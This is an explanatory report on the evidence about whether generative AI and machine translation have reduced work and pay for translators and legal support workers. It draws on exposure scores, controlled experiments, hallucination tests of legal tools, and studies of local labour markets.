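# Has generative AI displaced translators and legal support workers? The evidence so far

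## The two occupations, the tools, and how job loss to AI would show

Translators and legal support workers mainly produce and handle text. Translators convert written material from one language into another. Paralegals, legal assistants and legal secretaries find, draft, organise and file the documents that lawyers work with. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request, now does much of the same work in seconds and for very little money. Most generative AI tools for text run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions.

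Translators had capable translation software about six years before ChatGPT, and at least one large London law firm was testing an LLM tool the month ChatGPT was released. The two groups are therefore early test cases for many other occupations of whether AI that can do the tasks also displaces the workers. So far there is evidence of falling demand and pay for translators, but no clear fall in total employment of legal support workers.

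### What the workers do

US statistics treat translators and interpreters as one occupation, although the work differs. Interpreters work live, with speech or sign language, in places such as hospitals, courtrooms and conference halls. Translators work with written text, usually into their native language, and deliver anything from websites and user manuals to patients' records, contracts and novels. These descriptions come from *Interpreters and Translators*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. Nearly everything translators deliver is text, but they also do smaller tasks, such as building glossaries and, for freelancers, finding clients, setting prices and sending bills.

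Self-employed people held 28% of the 73,900 US jobs in the combined occupation in 2025, and the sector that includes translation agencies accounted for 30%. Schools accounted for 15% and hospitals for 7%. Schools and hospitals mostly need interpreters, so the self-employed share among translators is probably higher than 28%, but the Bureau gives no separate figure. Part-time work is also common.

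Paralegals have steadier employment and more varied work than translators. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, 74% of the occupation's 376,200 US jobs in 2024 were in legal services, mostly law firms, and most of the rest were in government and finance. Most paralegals work full time. Some of their typical duties are text work, such as researching laws and articles, drafting letters and contracts, reviewing trial transcripts, and keeping a case's documents in order. Their other duties include gathering the facts of a case, obtaining affidavits, handling exhibits at trial, and telephoning clients and witnesses to arrange interviews. In litigation they may carry the exhibits to the courtroom and set up the equipment. The Bureau also says that they spend most of their time with clients and colleagues, which doesn't quite fit the picture of a paralegal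 as someone who produces documents all day.

Legal secretaries do more of the clerical work. They type and format letters and court papers, keep lawyers' calendars and track filing deadlines. US statistics group them with other secretaries, so figures for "legal support workers" don't include them.

A machine that writes good text can therefore do most of a document translator's work but only part of a paralegal's. How much this protects paralegals depends on what employers do with the remaining work.

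### The tools

Google launched its translation service in 2006 and put it on Android phones in January 2010 (Pitman, 2021, *Google Translate*). The app had 100 million installs by January 2014 and a billion by March 2021. In its first decade, the service used statistical machine translation (MT), which split each sentence into words and phrases and translated them largely independently.

Neural MT replaced that method in 2016. A neural system reads the whole sentence, turns it into a series of numerical representations, and then writes the translation one word at a time, giving the most weight at each step to the source words that matter most for the next one. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, announced on 27 September that Google had switched all its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to the new system.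 Bilingual raters compared old and new output on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and found 55% to 85% fewer errors on several major language pairs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the technical report behind the launch, gives a reduction of roughly 60%. Le and Schuster acknowledged that the system still dropped words, got proper names and rare terms wrong, and translated each sentence without regard to the rest of the page. Within weeks, according to Google's *Found in translation*, neural MT covered translation between English and eight other languages, spoken natively by about a third of the world's people.

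OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but wrong answers (OpenAI, 2022). It was not a translation product, but it could translate, and unlike a translation engine it could also follow instructions about tone or terminology, shorten a text, or draft a new one. These abilities mattered more for legal work than anything Google Translate had done, because the text work in a law office is mostly drafting, summarising and searching.

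Translation quality kept rising as LLMs replaced the older neural systems. In the annual WMT contest, research groups and companies submit translations of the same texts, and in part of the contest annotators mark the errors in each entry and in a human translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reexamined these results and found that the human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The 2024 ranking shows that machines beat ordinary professional translations on contest texts, but not that they beat the best professionals, because the organisers use whatever human translation they happen to obtain and its quality varies with the translator. Google moved text translation in Google Translate to its Gemini LLM in December 2025 (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*).

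The same update brought a trial version of live speech translation through headphones, in more than 70 languages. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a later expansion of speech translation in video meetings to more than 2,000 language combinations, up from five languages that could be translated only to or from English. Interpreters thus now face a change similar to the one document translators faced in 2016.

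In law, the sequence began with Harvey, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's models. The London firm Allen & Overy announced in *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023) that it had been trying the tool since November 2022 and was now giving it to more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices. During the trial, the lawyers entered about 40,000 queries, or about eleven each over roughly three months, so most were sampling the tool rather than relying on it. The firm said that a lawyer had to review the output carefully.

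By 2026 the big AI companies were selling legal products directly. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts four launches in five months, by Anthropic in May, Google in August, OpenAI in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft's version works inside Word, which lawyers already use. It reviews contracts against a firm's standard positions, drafts agreements from approved precedents, extracts deadlines and obligations from a set of contracts, builds case chronologies, and turns meeting records into formal minutes. Paralegals do several of these tasks. Microsoft reported that about 1,800 early users kept about 70% of the edits its contract tool suggested, but it published no results on an independent legal test.

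### Post-editing

Translators used software long before machines could translate well. Computer-assisted translation tools keep a "translation memory", a database of previously translated sentences, and translators reuse the old version when a similar sentence turns up. In machine translation post-editing, often shortened to MTPE, the machine drafts the entire text, and the client or agency pays a person to correct the draft instead of translating from scratch.

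The editor compares the draft with the source sentence by sentence and accepts, repairs or discards the machine's version. The amount of repair depends on what the client has bought. ISO 18587, the international standard for this work, uses the term "full post-editing" when the result should be comparable to a human translation. Clients who only need to understand a text can buy a lighter correction.

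In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, a 2023 article in Understanding AI, Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, estimated that a machine draft with human correction cost about 60% as much as a conventional translation, and that many clients spent the saving on having more text translated. He thought translators could make up the difference by working faster. Many translators in the article doubted this, saying the drafts were often so poor that fixing them took longer than starting from scratch, and some had stopped accepting the work. Drafts have improved a good deal since then, so the complaint probably holds for fewer texts now.

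Whether a translator earns more or less an hour depends on how much faster they work and how far their rate per word falls. If the rate falls by the same 40% that the client saves, the translator must translate 67% more words an hour to earn what they did before (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). A translator who works only 30% faster earns 22% less an hour.

When a translation agency adopts machine translation, the translator usually becomes the person who checks its output. Law offices have no settled equivalent of that role for paralegals. When a firm adopts an LLM, the lawyer who used to check the paralegal's draft often checks the LLM's instead, so the LLM can take over the paralegal's drafting without creating an editing job for the paralegal.

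### What displacement looks like

Displacement means that machines do work people once did, leaving people with fewer jobs, hours or contracts, or lower pay, than they would otherwise have had. Layoffs make the news, but an employer can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. A client can send a freelancer six jobs a year instead of twelve, or the same twelve at a lower rate. The work can also get worse even if pay doesn't fall, as when a translator who used to write now spends the day looking for errors in text they didn't write, to tighter deadlines.

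A headcount captures only some of these changes. A self-employed translator who has lost half her contracts still counts as one job in the US figures. Her lost income does not appear in the official pay figures either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes self-employed workers from its wage data. Counting translators and interpreters together can also hide losses. If document translators were half of the occupation and lost a fifth of their jobs while interpreters gained a fifth, the total would not change.

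Slower hiring reduces total employment, but the effect is delayed and small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 39,300 paralegal openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation, which is about a tenth of all paralegal jobs. If employers left one in five of these openings unfilled, employment would shrink by about 2% in a year without any layoffs, and a change of that size is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. People looking for their first paralegal job would notice the slowdown much sooner.

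Headcount and pay can move in opposite directions, so looking only at the number of jobs can miss a problem. According to Understanding AI, the number of US translators and interpreters rose by 19% between 2010 and 2021, while their median income fell by 8% after inflation.

Economists call AI a substitute for a kind of worker if its use lowers demand for that worker's labour, and a complement if its use raises that demand. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure can lead to either outcome. For example, a translator might lose clients to translation software, or the software might let her charge so much less per page that she gets more work.

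### When cheaper text means less work

Which of these happens depends partly on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%; at 1.5, it raises it by about 1.5%.

Suppose that post-editing raises a translator's output per hour by 60%. The figure is an assumption for the sake of the sum, not a measurement. Suppose also that competition passes the whole gain on to clients, so that a translator's hourly earnings stay the same and the price per word falls to 1/1.6 of its old level, a cut of 37.5%. With a constant elasticity *e*, the number of words that clients buy then goes up by a factor of 1.6^e. Each word takes 1/1.6 as much time as before. So the hours of human work that clients pay for change by a factor of

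1.6^e ÷ 1.6 = 1.6^(e−1).

An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves the hours unchanged, because the extra words take up all the time the software saves. The hours fall if the elasticity is below 1 and rise if it is above 1.

If clients also send 40% of the enlarged volume of work to the machine with no human involved, because raw output is good enough for those texts, the remaining hours are 0.6 × 1.6^(e−1).

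| Price elasticity of demand | Change in hours if people post-edit everything | Change in hours if 40% of the work then goes to machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −21% | −53% |
| 1 | 0% | −40% |
| 1.5 | +26% | −24% |

Even buyers who respond strongly to price do not make up for translators losing 40% of the work altogether. Demand would need an elasticity of about 2.1 to bring translators back to where they started. The same technology can therefore go from complementing translators to substituting for them once some texts no longer pass through a human, even if nothing else about the market changes. Post-editing can look safe for years and then stop being safe fairly quickly.

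The calculation assumes that the elasticity stays constant over a price cut of more than a third, which nobody knows to be true. It also makes the strong assumption that the productivity gain is fully passed through to prices. If prices fell by only 20% on the same productivity gain, then at an elasticity of 1.5 hours would fall by about 13%, compared with a 26% rise under full pass-through. The difference would go either to translators, whose hourly earnings would rise by 28%, or to the agencies that sell their work.

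There is a good argument that demand for translation is highly elastic. According to Understanding AI, organisations produce billions of documents a year and translate only a tiny fraction of them, and Lommel thought the usual alternative to a cheap translation was no translation. But people will most readily accept raw machine output for the documents nobody used to pay to translate, so much of the new demand may not create work for translators. The elasticity of demand for legal work is harder to guess. A lawsuit needs a certain number of filings whatever they cost, which suggests low elasticity, but many people who could use a lawyer go without one because of the price.

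### Which tasks the machine takes

The calculation above treats every hour of translation as the same, but jobs combine different tasks. MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that it matters a great deal which of those tasks are automated.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two US office jobs that both lost many routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and computed prices. Between 1980 and 2018, employment of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Over the same period, employment of inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

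Their explanation is that a worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine does not, and some of those tasks need much more training than others. Accounting software took over the simple bookkeeping and left the problem-solving, so fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. In the stockroom, computers took over the skilled work of pricing and record-keeping and left counting and shelving, so many more people could do the job, and wages fell. By this reasoning, automating an occupation's inexpert tasks generally raises pay and reduces employment, while automating its expert tasks lowers pay and increases employment.

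To test this beyond two examples, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored each task's expertise from the vocabulary in its description, treating rare words specific to one field as a sign of specialised knowledge. Their essay for a general audience, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), gives the main result, that an occupation's wages rose by 18% when its expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as losing tasks tended to lower an occupation's employment and gaining them tended to raise it. The two effects can reinforce or offset each other. When a machine takes over expert tasks, there is less work left to do, but more people qualify to do it. Teaching slides from MIT (2026) illustrate the theory with two occupations that each lose 25% of their tasks. Employment rises and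 wages stall or fall in the one that loses expert tasks, while wages rise and employment stalls or falls in the one that loses inexpert tasks.

Generative AI may make translators' expertise less valuable, because it can now produce fluent text in another language, which is the expert part of the job. Understanding AI compares translators to taxi drivers. New York once tested its drivers on their knowledge of the city, until smartphones gave that knowledge to anyone with a car. The job became easier to enter and worse for the people already in it. The comparison is weaker where AI translates only the easy texts. Barbara Leon, a freelance legal translator, said in the same article that there were 20 or 30 ways to render the legal concept of a trust in Spanish, and choosing among them takes knowledge of two legal systems. A translator left with only that kind of work has a more expert job than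 before, and the theory predicts higher pay for fewer people.

Paralegals are harder to classify, because a task can be expert in one occupation and inexpert in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is minor for a professor but central for an editorial assistant. First drafts and legal research look similar, since they are support work for a lawyer but skilled work for a paralegal. A tool that does them would then make the lawyer's remaining tasks more valuable and the paralegal's less valuable.

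Two assumptions limit how well the theory applies to translators and paralegals. The first is that workers keep doing whatever tasks in their occupation the machine leaves. But if a lawyer can get the first draft from software, the firm may give the scheduling and filing to a secretary and do without the paralegal. The second is that the elasticity of demand is above one, so in Autor and Thompson's model cheaper output never saturates the market. They acknowledge that saturation is a plausible alternative explanation for the shrinking number of accounting clerks. It deserves at least equal weight for translators and paralegals, because the elasticity of demand for their work is an open question.

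### How studies separate AI from everything else

Suppose that translators on a freelance platform, a website where clients hire people for short jobs, averaged 10 jobs a month before ChatGPT's release and 7 a month a year after it. Some or all of that drop may have other causes. Clients may have cut their budgets that year, or more translators may have joined the site and split the same work. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, we would need to know how many jobs the translators would have won without it, a number called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every study has to estimate it, and that estimate is usually the weakest part of the study.

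A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the technology left alone. Suppose translators on a freelance site went from 10 jobs a month to 7 after ChatGPT's release, while freelancers whose work chatbots barely touch went from 10 to 9. The best guess is that translators would also have gone to 9 without ChatGPT, so its estimated effect is a loss of two jobs a month, not three. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the technology. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier years, which is a particular concern for translators because neural machine translation was already cutting into their market before 2022. The study will also understate the damage if translators who lose work start bidding for the other group's jobs, because that group then loses work too.

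Sometimes every group uses the technology, and only the amount of use varies. Cities where people use MT heavily might have lost more translation jobs than others, but they may also have more trade or more immigrants, which affect demand for translators directly. An instrumental variable is something that changes how much people use the technology and affects the outcome only through that use. Google's staged launch of neural MT in November 2016 is a possible candidate, because eight languages got it before the rest. If the launch raised the share of clients relying on MT by 20 percentage points in those languages relative to the others, and translators' relative income in them fell by 4%, dividing 4% by 20 points would give an income loss of 2% for every 10 points of extra use. This estimate is valid only if the launch affected translators through MT use alone. But Google started with some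 of the world's most widely spoken languages, whose translation markets may have been changing for other reasons, and the data cannot fully settle whether they were.

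## What task scores and controlled experiments show

Comparing an occupation before and after a new tool arrives takes years of market data. Researchers who wanted earlier evidence scored occupations by how much of their work AI could do, or ran experiments in which people did the same work with and without AI. These methods measure what AI can do for a worker or in place of one, but they don't measure jobs. Most of the disagreement about them concerns how much researchers can infer about employment from AI's capabilities.

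### How researchers build an exposure score

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, sponsored by the US Department of Labor. One paralegal task, as quoted by the occupational data website Singulariki, is to "gather and analyze research data, such as statutes, decisions, and legal articles". To score the task, someone has to decide whether AI helps with it, and how much.

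*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if an LLM would cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. Many later researchers have used this rule. Raters mark a task E1 if a plain chatbot is enough, E2 if the saving needs extra software built around the model, and E0 otherwise. A 40% time saving therefore gets the same score, E0, as no saving.

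A rater in 2023 would probably have chosen E2 for the legal research task. ChatGPT alone could not search an up-to-date legal database and sometimes made up cases, but software that connected an LLM to such a database could plausibly have halved the time the task took. Eloundou and colleagues mention one such product, Casetext.

The next step combines the task ratings into a score for the whole occupation. E1 tasks count as 1 and E0 tasks as 0. E2 tasks count as 0 in a measure called alpha, one half in beta, and 1 in zeta. O*NET labels tasks as core or supplemental, and many of the calculations give core tasks double weight.

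Suppose a paralegal had only three tasks: legal research (core, E2), drafting letters (core, E1) and filing pleadings with court clerks (supplemental, E0). The weights are 2, 2 and 1. Alpha is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%; beta is (1 + 2) ÷ 5, or 60%; and zeta is (2 + 2) ÷ 5, or 80%. The same three judgements give a score of 40% or 80%, depending on how fully the formula counts E2 tasks, which rely on software that in many cases nobody had yet built. With the full task list and human raters, paralegals score 45% on beta, according to Singulariki's *Legal Support Workers*. The average occupation scores about 30%.

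The ratings are also rougher than the percentages make them look. Eloundou and colleagues did some of the rating themselves and gave the rest to annotators who had worked on OpenAI's models. These raters knew LLMs well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly rated activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. GPT-4 also rated the tasks. On whether a plain chatbot could halve the time a task takes, it agreed with the human raters 81% of the time. But both marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. Averages over an occupation's task list are steadier than any single rating because some of the errors cancel.

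### Where translators and legal support workers rank

In the human ratings, translators and interpreters had the highest alpha of any occupation, at 76.5%, and the third-highest beta, at 82.4%, behind survey researchers and writers. Raters would produce these scores by marking 13 of 17 tasks as E1, two as E2 and two as E0. So in early 2023, when models were much weaker than today's, people who knew the technology thought a chatbot could halve the time needed for about three-quarters of the job's tasks.

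Legal secretaries scored 100% in GPT-4's ratings on zeta, the most generous measure, but GPT-4 gave 86 occupations a perfect score, while human raters gave one to only 15. Translators and legal secretaries also rank high on a separate index from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. In Singulariki's tabulation of the 2025 edition, translators have a mean task exposure of 59%, higher than 97% of occupations, and legal secretaries have 55%, higher than 93%.

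These scores all come from judgements about what AI could do. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, started instead from what people did with it. They are Microsoft researchers, and they took about 100,000 US conversations with the company's free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, plus another 100,000 in which users had clicked thumbs up or down. An LLM matched each conversation to a list of 332 general work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. For each activity the researchers then checked three things:

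- whether it made up at least 0.05% of use, and if not, they counted it as zero;
- how often Copilot completed the user's task;
- how often Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate share of that kind of work.

An occupation's applicability score combines these three numbers for all its activities, weighted by their importance to the job. Translators and interpreters had the highest score of 785 occupations, at 0.49. Activities that passed the usage threshold made up 98% of their work, Copilot completed 88% of the relevant conversations, and in 57% of them it could do at least a moderate share of the work. The score is the product of these three percentages.

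Legal support workers, a group that excludes legal secretaries, scored 0.06, the same as agricultural workers and construction helpers and far below the group that includes lawyers (0.17). Paralegals hold about four-fifths of legal support jobs, so their score cannot be much above 0.08.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed (2023 ratings) | Applicability score (2024 Copilot use) |
|---|---|---|
| Translators and interpreters | 82% (human raters, beta) | 0.49 |
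| Paralegals | 45% (human raters, beta) | 0.08 at most |
| Legal secretaries | 100% (GPT-4, zeta) | 0.24 (all secretaries) |

Across all occupations, the two approaches agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.73), so paralegals are something of an exception. Some of the gap may be real, since paralegals spend a lot of time with clients, witnesses and exhibits. But much of it probably comes from the data. Few law firms would let staff paste a client's file into a free consumer chatbot, and Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out specialised tools. Activities below the usage threshold also count as zero. In Anthropic's usage data from January 2026, the legal research task made up 0.3% of conversations with its chatbot Claude, according to Singulariki. That is six times Microsoft's threshold, although the two aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers a single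 task and Microsoft's threshold applies to a general work activity. Applicability scores also rose during the nine months of Microsoft's data, mostly because users brought a wider range of tasks. For paralegals, the human ratings are probably the better guide.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

On 27 August 2026 the US government published a classification that merges five existing measures. Three of them, including Eloundou's, rate what AI could do. The other two record what people did with AI, using Claude data from Anthropic and the Copilot data from Microsoft. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains its method in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It converted each score to a percentile rank, took the median rank of the three ratings and the median rank of the two usage measures, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate,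 high and very high groups. The top group has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, according to TechInformed.

Translators rank first in Microsoft's measure and at or near the top of Eloundou's, so this method almost certainly places them in the "very high" group. Paralegals are harder to place. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so an occupation at the 10th percentile in Microsoft's data and the 80th in Anthropic's would rank at the 45th. Paralegals' very low score based on a 2024 consumer chatbot therefore pulls down their official 2026 rating.

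The categories are relative, so "very high" means higher than most other occupations, not that AI can do most of the work. They are also partly out of date, because the three ratings assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023. The Bureau warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, pay or replacement. For example, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top group, but the Bureau expects employment to fall by 5% in customer service and grow by nearly 4% in web development by 2035.

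Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics use exposure estimates to choose which occupations to study more closely, but they adjust a projection only where they find convincing evidence for a change, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Legal services is one of the areas where they made most of their AI-related changes.

### Experiments with translators

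An experiment can measure how much time AI saves on a task, while an exposure score depends on someone's guess that AI would halve that time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Merali recruited 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks. They worked with one of 13 LLMs or in a control condition. The models differed in how much computing power had gone into training them, so Merali could estimate how much translators benefit from better models. He registered his plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

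For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. The improvement in grades is modest, enough to move a translator from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Earnings rose more than speed, presumably because better translations also earned some extra pay.

The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. There are two possible explanations, and which one is right matters more for employment than the size of the gain. One is that the model supplies what weaker translators lack, so they catch up with stronger ones. That would lower the pay of the stronger ones, by Autor and Thompson's reasoning that a skill loses value when more people can do the work. The other is that people hand in the machine's text unchanged, which *AI and jobs*, a research review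 by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), calls "passive pasting". An experiment would still show a large productivity gain for the weakest workers, but they would have added nothing, and a client could have pasted the text into the machine directly.

The result on earnings doesn't carry over to the market, because the researcher sets the pay in an experiment. Clients and agencies normally set it, and they know the work has become faster. A translator whose rate per word falls by 40% has to produce 67% more an hour to earn the same. If each tenfold increase in a model's compute raises output by 12.3%, that would take about 4.4 such increases, or roughly 25,000 times the compute. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it leaves out any time that even the weakest model saves compared with using none, and because models also improve in ways other than compute. Still, an experimental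 gain of 16% is small next to the rate cuts that translators describe.

The models in this trial are now at least two years old. A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered consulting, data analysis and management tasks instead. Machine translations now beat ordinary professional ones on contest texts, so a more useful experiment would test whether clients can tell a raw machine translation from an edited one.

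### Experiments with law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed each task, and had graders mark the results without knowing who had used the model. Students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most, as in Merali's trial.

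Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). One was Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a database of legal sources and the model answers from the passages found. The other was o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, which plans its response before giving it. The trial ran from 1 October to 4 November 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

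The trial had 127 students from the University of Michigan and the University of Minnesota (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Each did six tasks that the researchers had developed with practising lawyers, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract or memo, and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, in random combinations. The researchers could therefore compare each student's work across the three conditions, so a few unusually good students in one group couldn't distort the result. The trial produced about 760 pieces of work, which is a lot for its size.

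This time both tools clearly improved the quality of the work as well as its speed, whereas GPT-4, about a generation earlier, had mostly saved time. Law firms can now buy far stronger models, so these late-2024 results probably understate what the software can do today.

Another worry is that people who rely on the software stop thinking for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026 by Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors, Nick Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, reports a further trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. In *Questioning Everything We Think We Know About AI in Law*, an episode of the podcast Between the Briefs about his experiments, Schwarcz talked about "sustained cognitive benefits" from AI. A lasting benefit would support the view that AI complements legal workers,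 but it might not extend to paralegals with ten years' experience, because law students are still learning to reason about law.

All of these trials recruited law students, who are closer to junior lawyers than to paralegals. The students drafted and analysed, but did no follow-up work such as telephoning witnesses or chasing missing signatures. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same limitation across the field, with more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed using simple, well-defined tasks. They also found that workers' productivity rose by about 20% to 60% in controlled trials, but by 15% to 30% in field experiments, where people used AI in their normal work. A fair guess is therefore that gains in a law office would be smaller than those in controlled trials.

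These trials cannot show whether a gain for lawyers is a loss for paralegals. That would require comparing a lawyer who has AI but no paralegal with a lawyer who has a paralegal and perhaps AI too, and none of the trials included those two teams. Schwarcz argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the right test is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't. He is right about the quality of legal advice, but that test doesn't measure the effect on paralegals' jobs.

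### How often the legal tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval as the solution to made-up cases. Casetext advertised it as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. At Stanford, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran the first preregistered test of such claims, reported in *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools they tested from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone.

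These figures are for products from 2024 and should not be quoted as error rates for current tools, because the underlying models and the searches that feed them have improved a great deal. They are still useful for showing how errors affect the time that AI saves.

Suppose a paralegal answers a research question in 60 minutes and software answers it in 5. Someone then spends 20 minutes checking the software's answer against the cited cases, and redoes the work by hand if it is wrong. These times are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If one answer in four is wrong, which is within the 2024 range, the average time is 5 + 20 + (0.25 × 60) = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If one in twenty is wrong, the average is 28 minutes, a saving of just over half. Checking takes 20 of those 28 minutes, so a more accurate tool would save at most 3 more minutes unless the firm checked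 less. Skipping the check would cut the time to 5 minutes.

How many legal research jobs are lost depends partly on when firms decide they can trust the output. Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the value of LLMs to lawyers depends on whether they can rely on the answers without going back to the original documents. Until they can, somebody has to check the answers. If checking takes half as long as the research did, a lawyer who does it replaces an hour of the paralegal's work with half an hour of their own. If the paralegal does the checking, the firm still needs the paralegal but can get through about twice as much research with the same staff.

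### What the scores and trials leave out

Time saved on a task would lead directly to lost jobs only if the amount of work were fixed, everyone could do without the worker, and nothing else in the job mattered. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still grew, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Cheaper legal work or translation could also bring in more customers if demand is elastic enough. So far, high AI applicability scores have not gone together with broad job losses. US occupations with the highest scores grew overall between 2019 and 2024, according to slides from the Chicago Fed, but most of that period came before people used LLMs much at work.

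OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives other reasons why an occupation can survive when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, the work may require someone to be physically present, or an institution may need a human to be accountable. Accountability matters in both translation and legal support, but it doesn't protect the two occupations equally. A company that signs a contract in a language nobody there can read may well pay a translator to take responsibility for the wording. In a law firm, the lawyer answers to the court for a filing, whoever drafted it, so accountability protects the lawyer's job more than the paralegal's. Paralegals have to rely more on work that needs a person on the telephone or in the courtroom.

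Exposure scores also treat an occupation as a list of separate tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that all five of its sources ignore bottlenecks and how tasks depend on each other. A paralegal who has read every document in a case to summarise them will notice more quickly when a witness contradicts one of them. If software does the summarising, the firm saves those hours but may lose that knowledge, and an exposure score would count only the hours saved.

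The largest omission from this kind of data is clients who use AI instead of hiring a professional. In Merali's experiment, every text went to a professional translator because he had hired 300 of them to translate. Such experiments leave out the company that runs its product manual through Google Translate and publishes the result, and the small business that asks a chatbot to explain a lease and never calls a law firm. An experiment could show that translators with AI work 50% faster and produce better translations even while half of their clients were leaving. Finding out whether clients are leaving requires data on how much work translators get and what they earn.

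## The number of translators since Google Translate

Employment of interpreters and translators in the US rose from about 20,000 in 2001 to more than 50,000 in 2021, according to *Bridging language barriers* (2023), a chapter in an OECD skills report. These figures seem to cover employees only. Most of the growth came early. According to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026, growth became very slow after around 2010, and translators' pay began to decline relative to the average for the whole economy.

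Google put its translation app on Android phones in January 2010, so the timing fits. But the US was also coming out of a deep recession that year, and many of the schools and public bodies that employ interpreters were short of money. Any effect of the app cannot be separated from the effects of the recession and tight budgets using a single national series.

### Comparing 695 local labour markets

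Two economic historians at Oxford, Llanos-Paredes and Frey, instead compared 695 local labour markets in the US to see whether translator employment after 2010 grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Google Translate became available everywhere in the country at once, but people took it up faster in some areas than in others.

Nobody records how much MT each city uses, so they used Google searches for the service as a stand-in. The employment figures came from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the research. The researchers added data on wages and job advertisements. In simplified form, the comparison is:

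growth in translator jobs in an area = *a* + *b* × growth in MT use there + other local factors

Coconote gives *b* as about −0.7, and Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news summary, gives it as −0.71. At −0.7, if machine translation use grew by 5 percentage points more in one city than in an otherwise similar one, translator employment there would grow by about 3.5 percentage points less, for example 6.5% instead of 10%.

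*b* could be negative even if Google Translate displaced no one. If a hospital in a small city cannot find a Vietnamese interpreter, its staff may start using the app. Searches would then rise where translators are scarce, which is the same pattern displacement would produce. Immigration could instead hide a loss, because a city with many new arrivals has both more people looking up Google Translate and more work for interpreters.

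Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable to address such problems and report that it supported the negative result. A valid instrument is hard to find when comparing cities, because most things that lead people to use Google Translate, such as immigration, tourism and foreign trade, also create work for translators.

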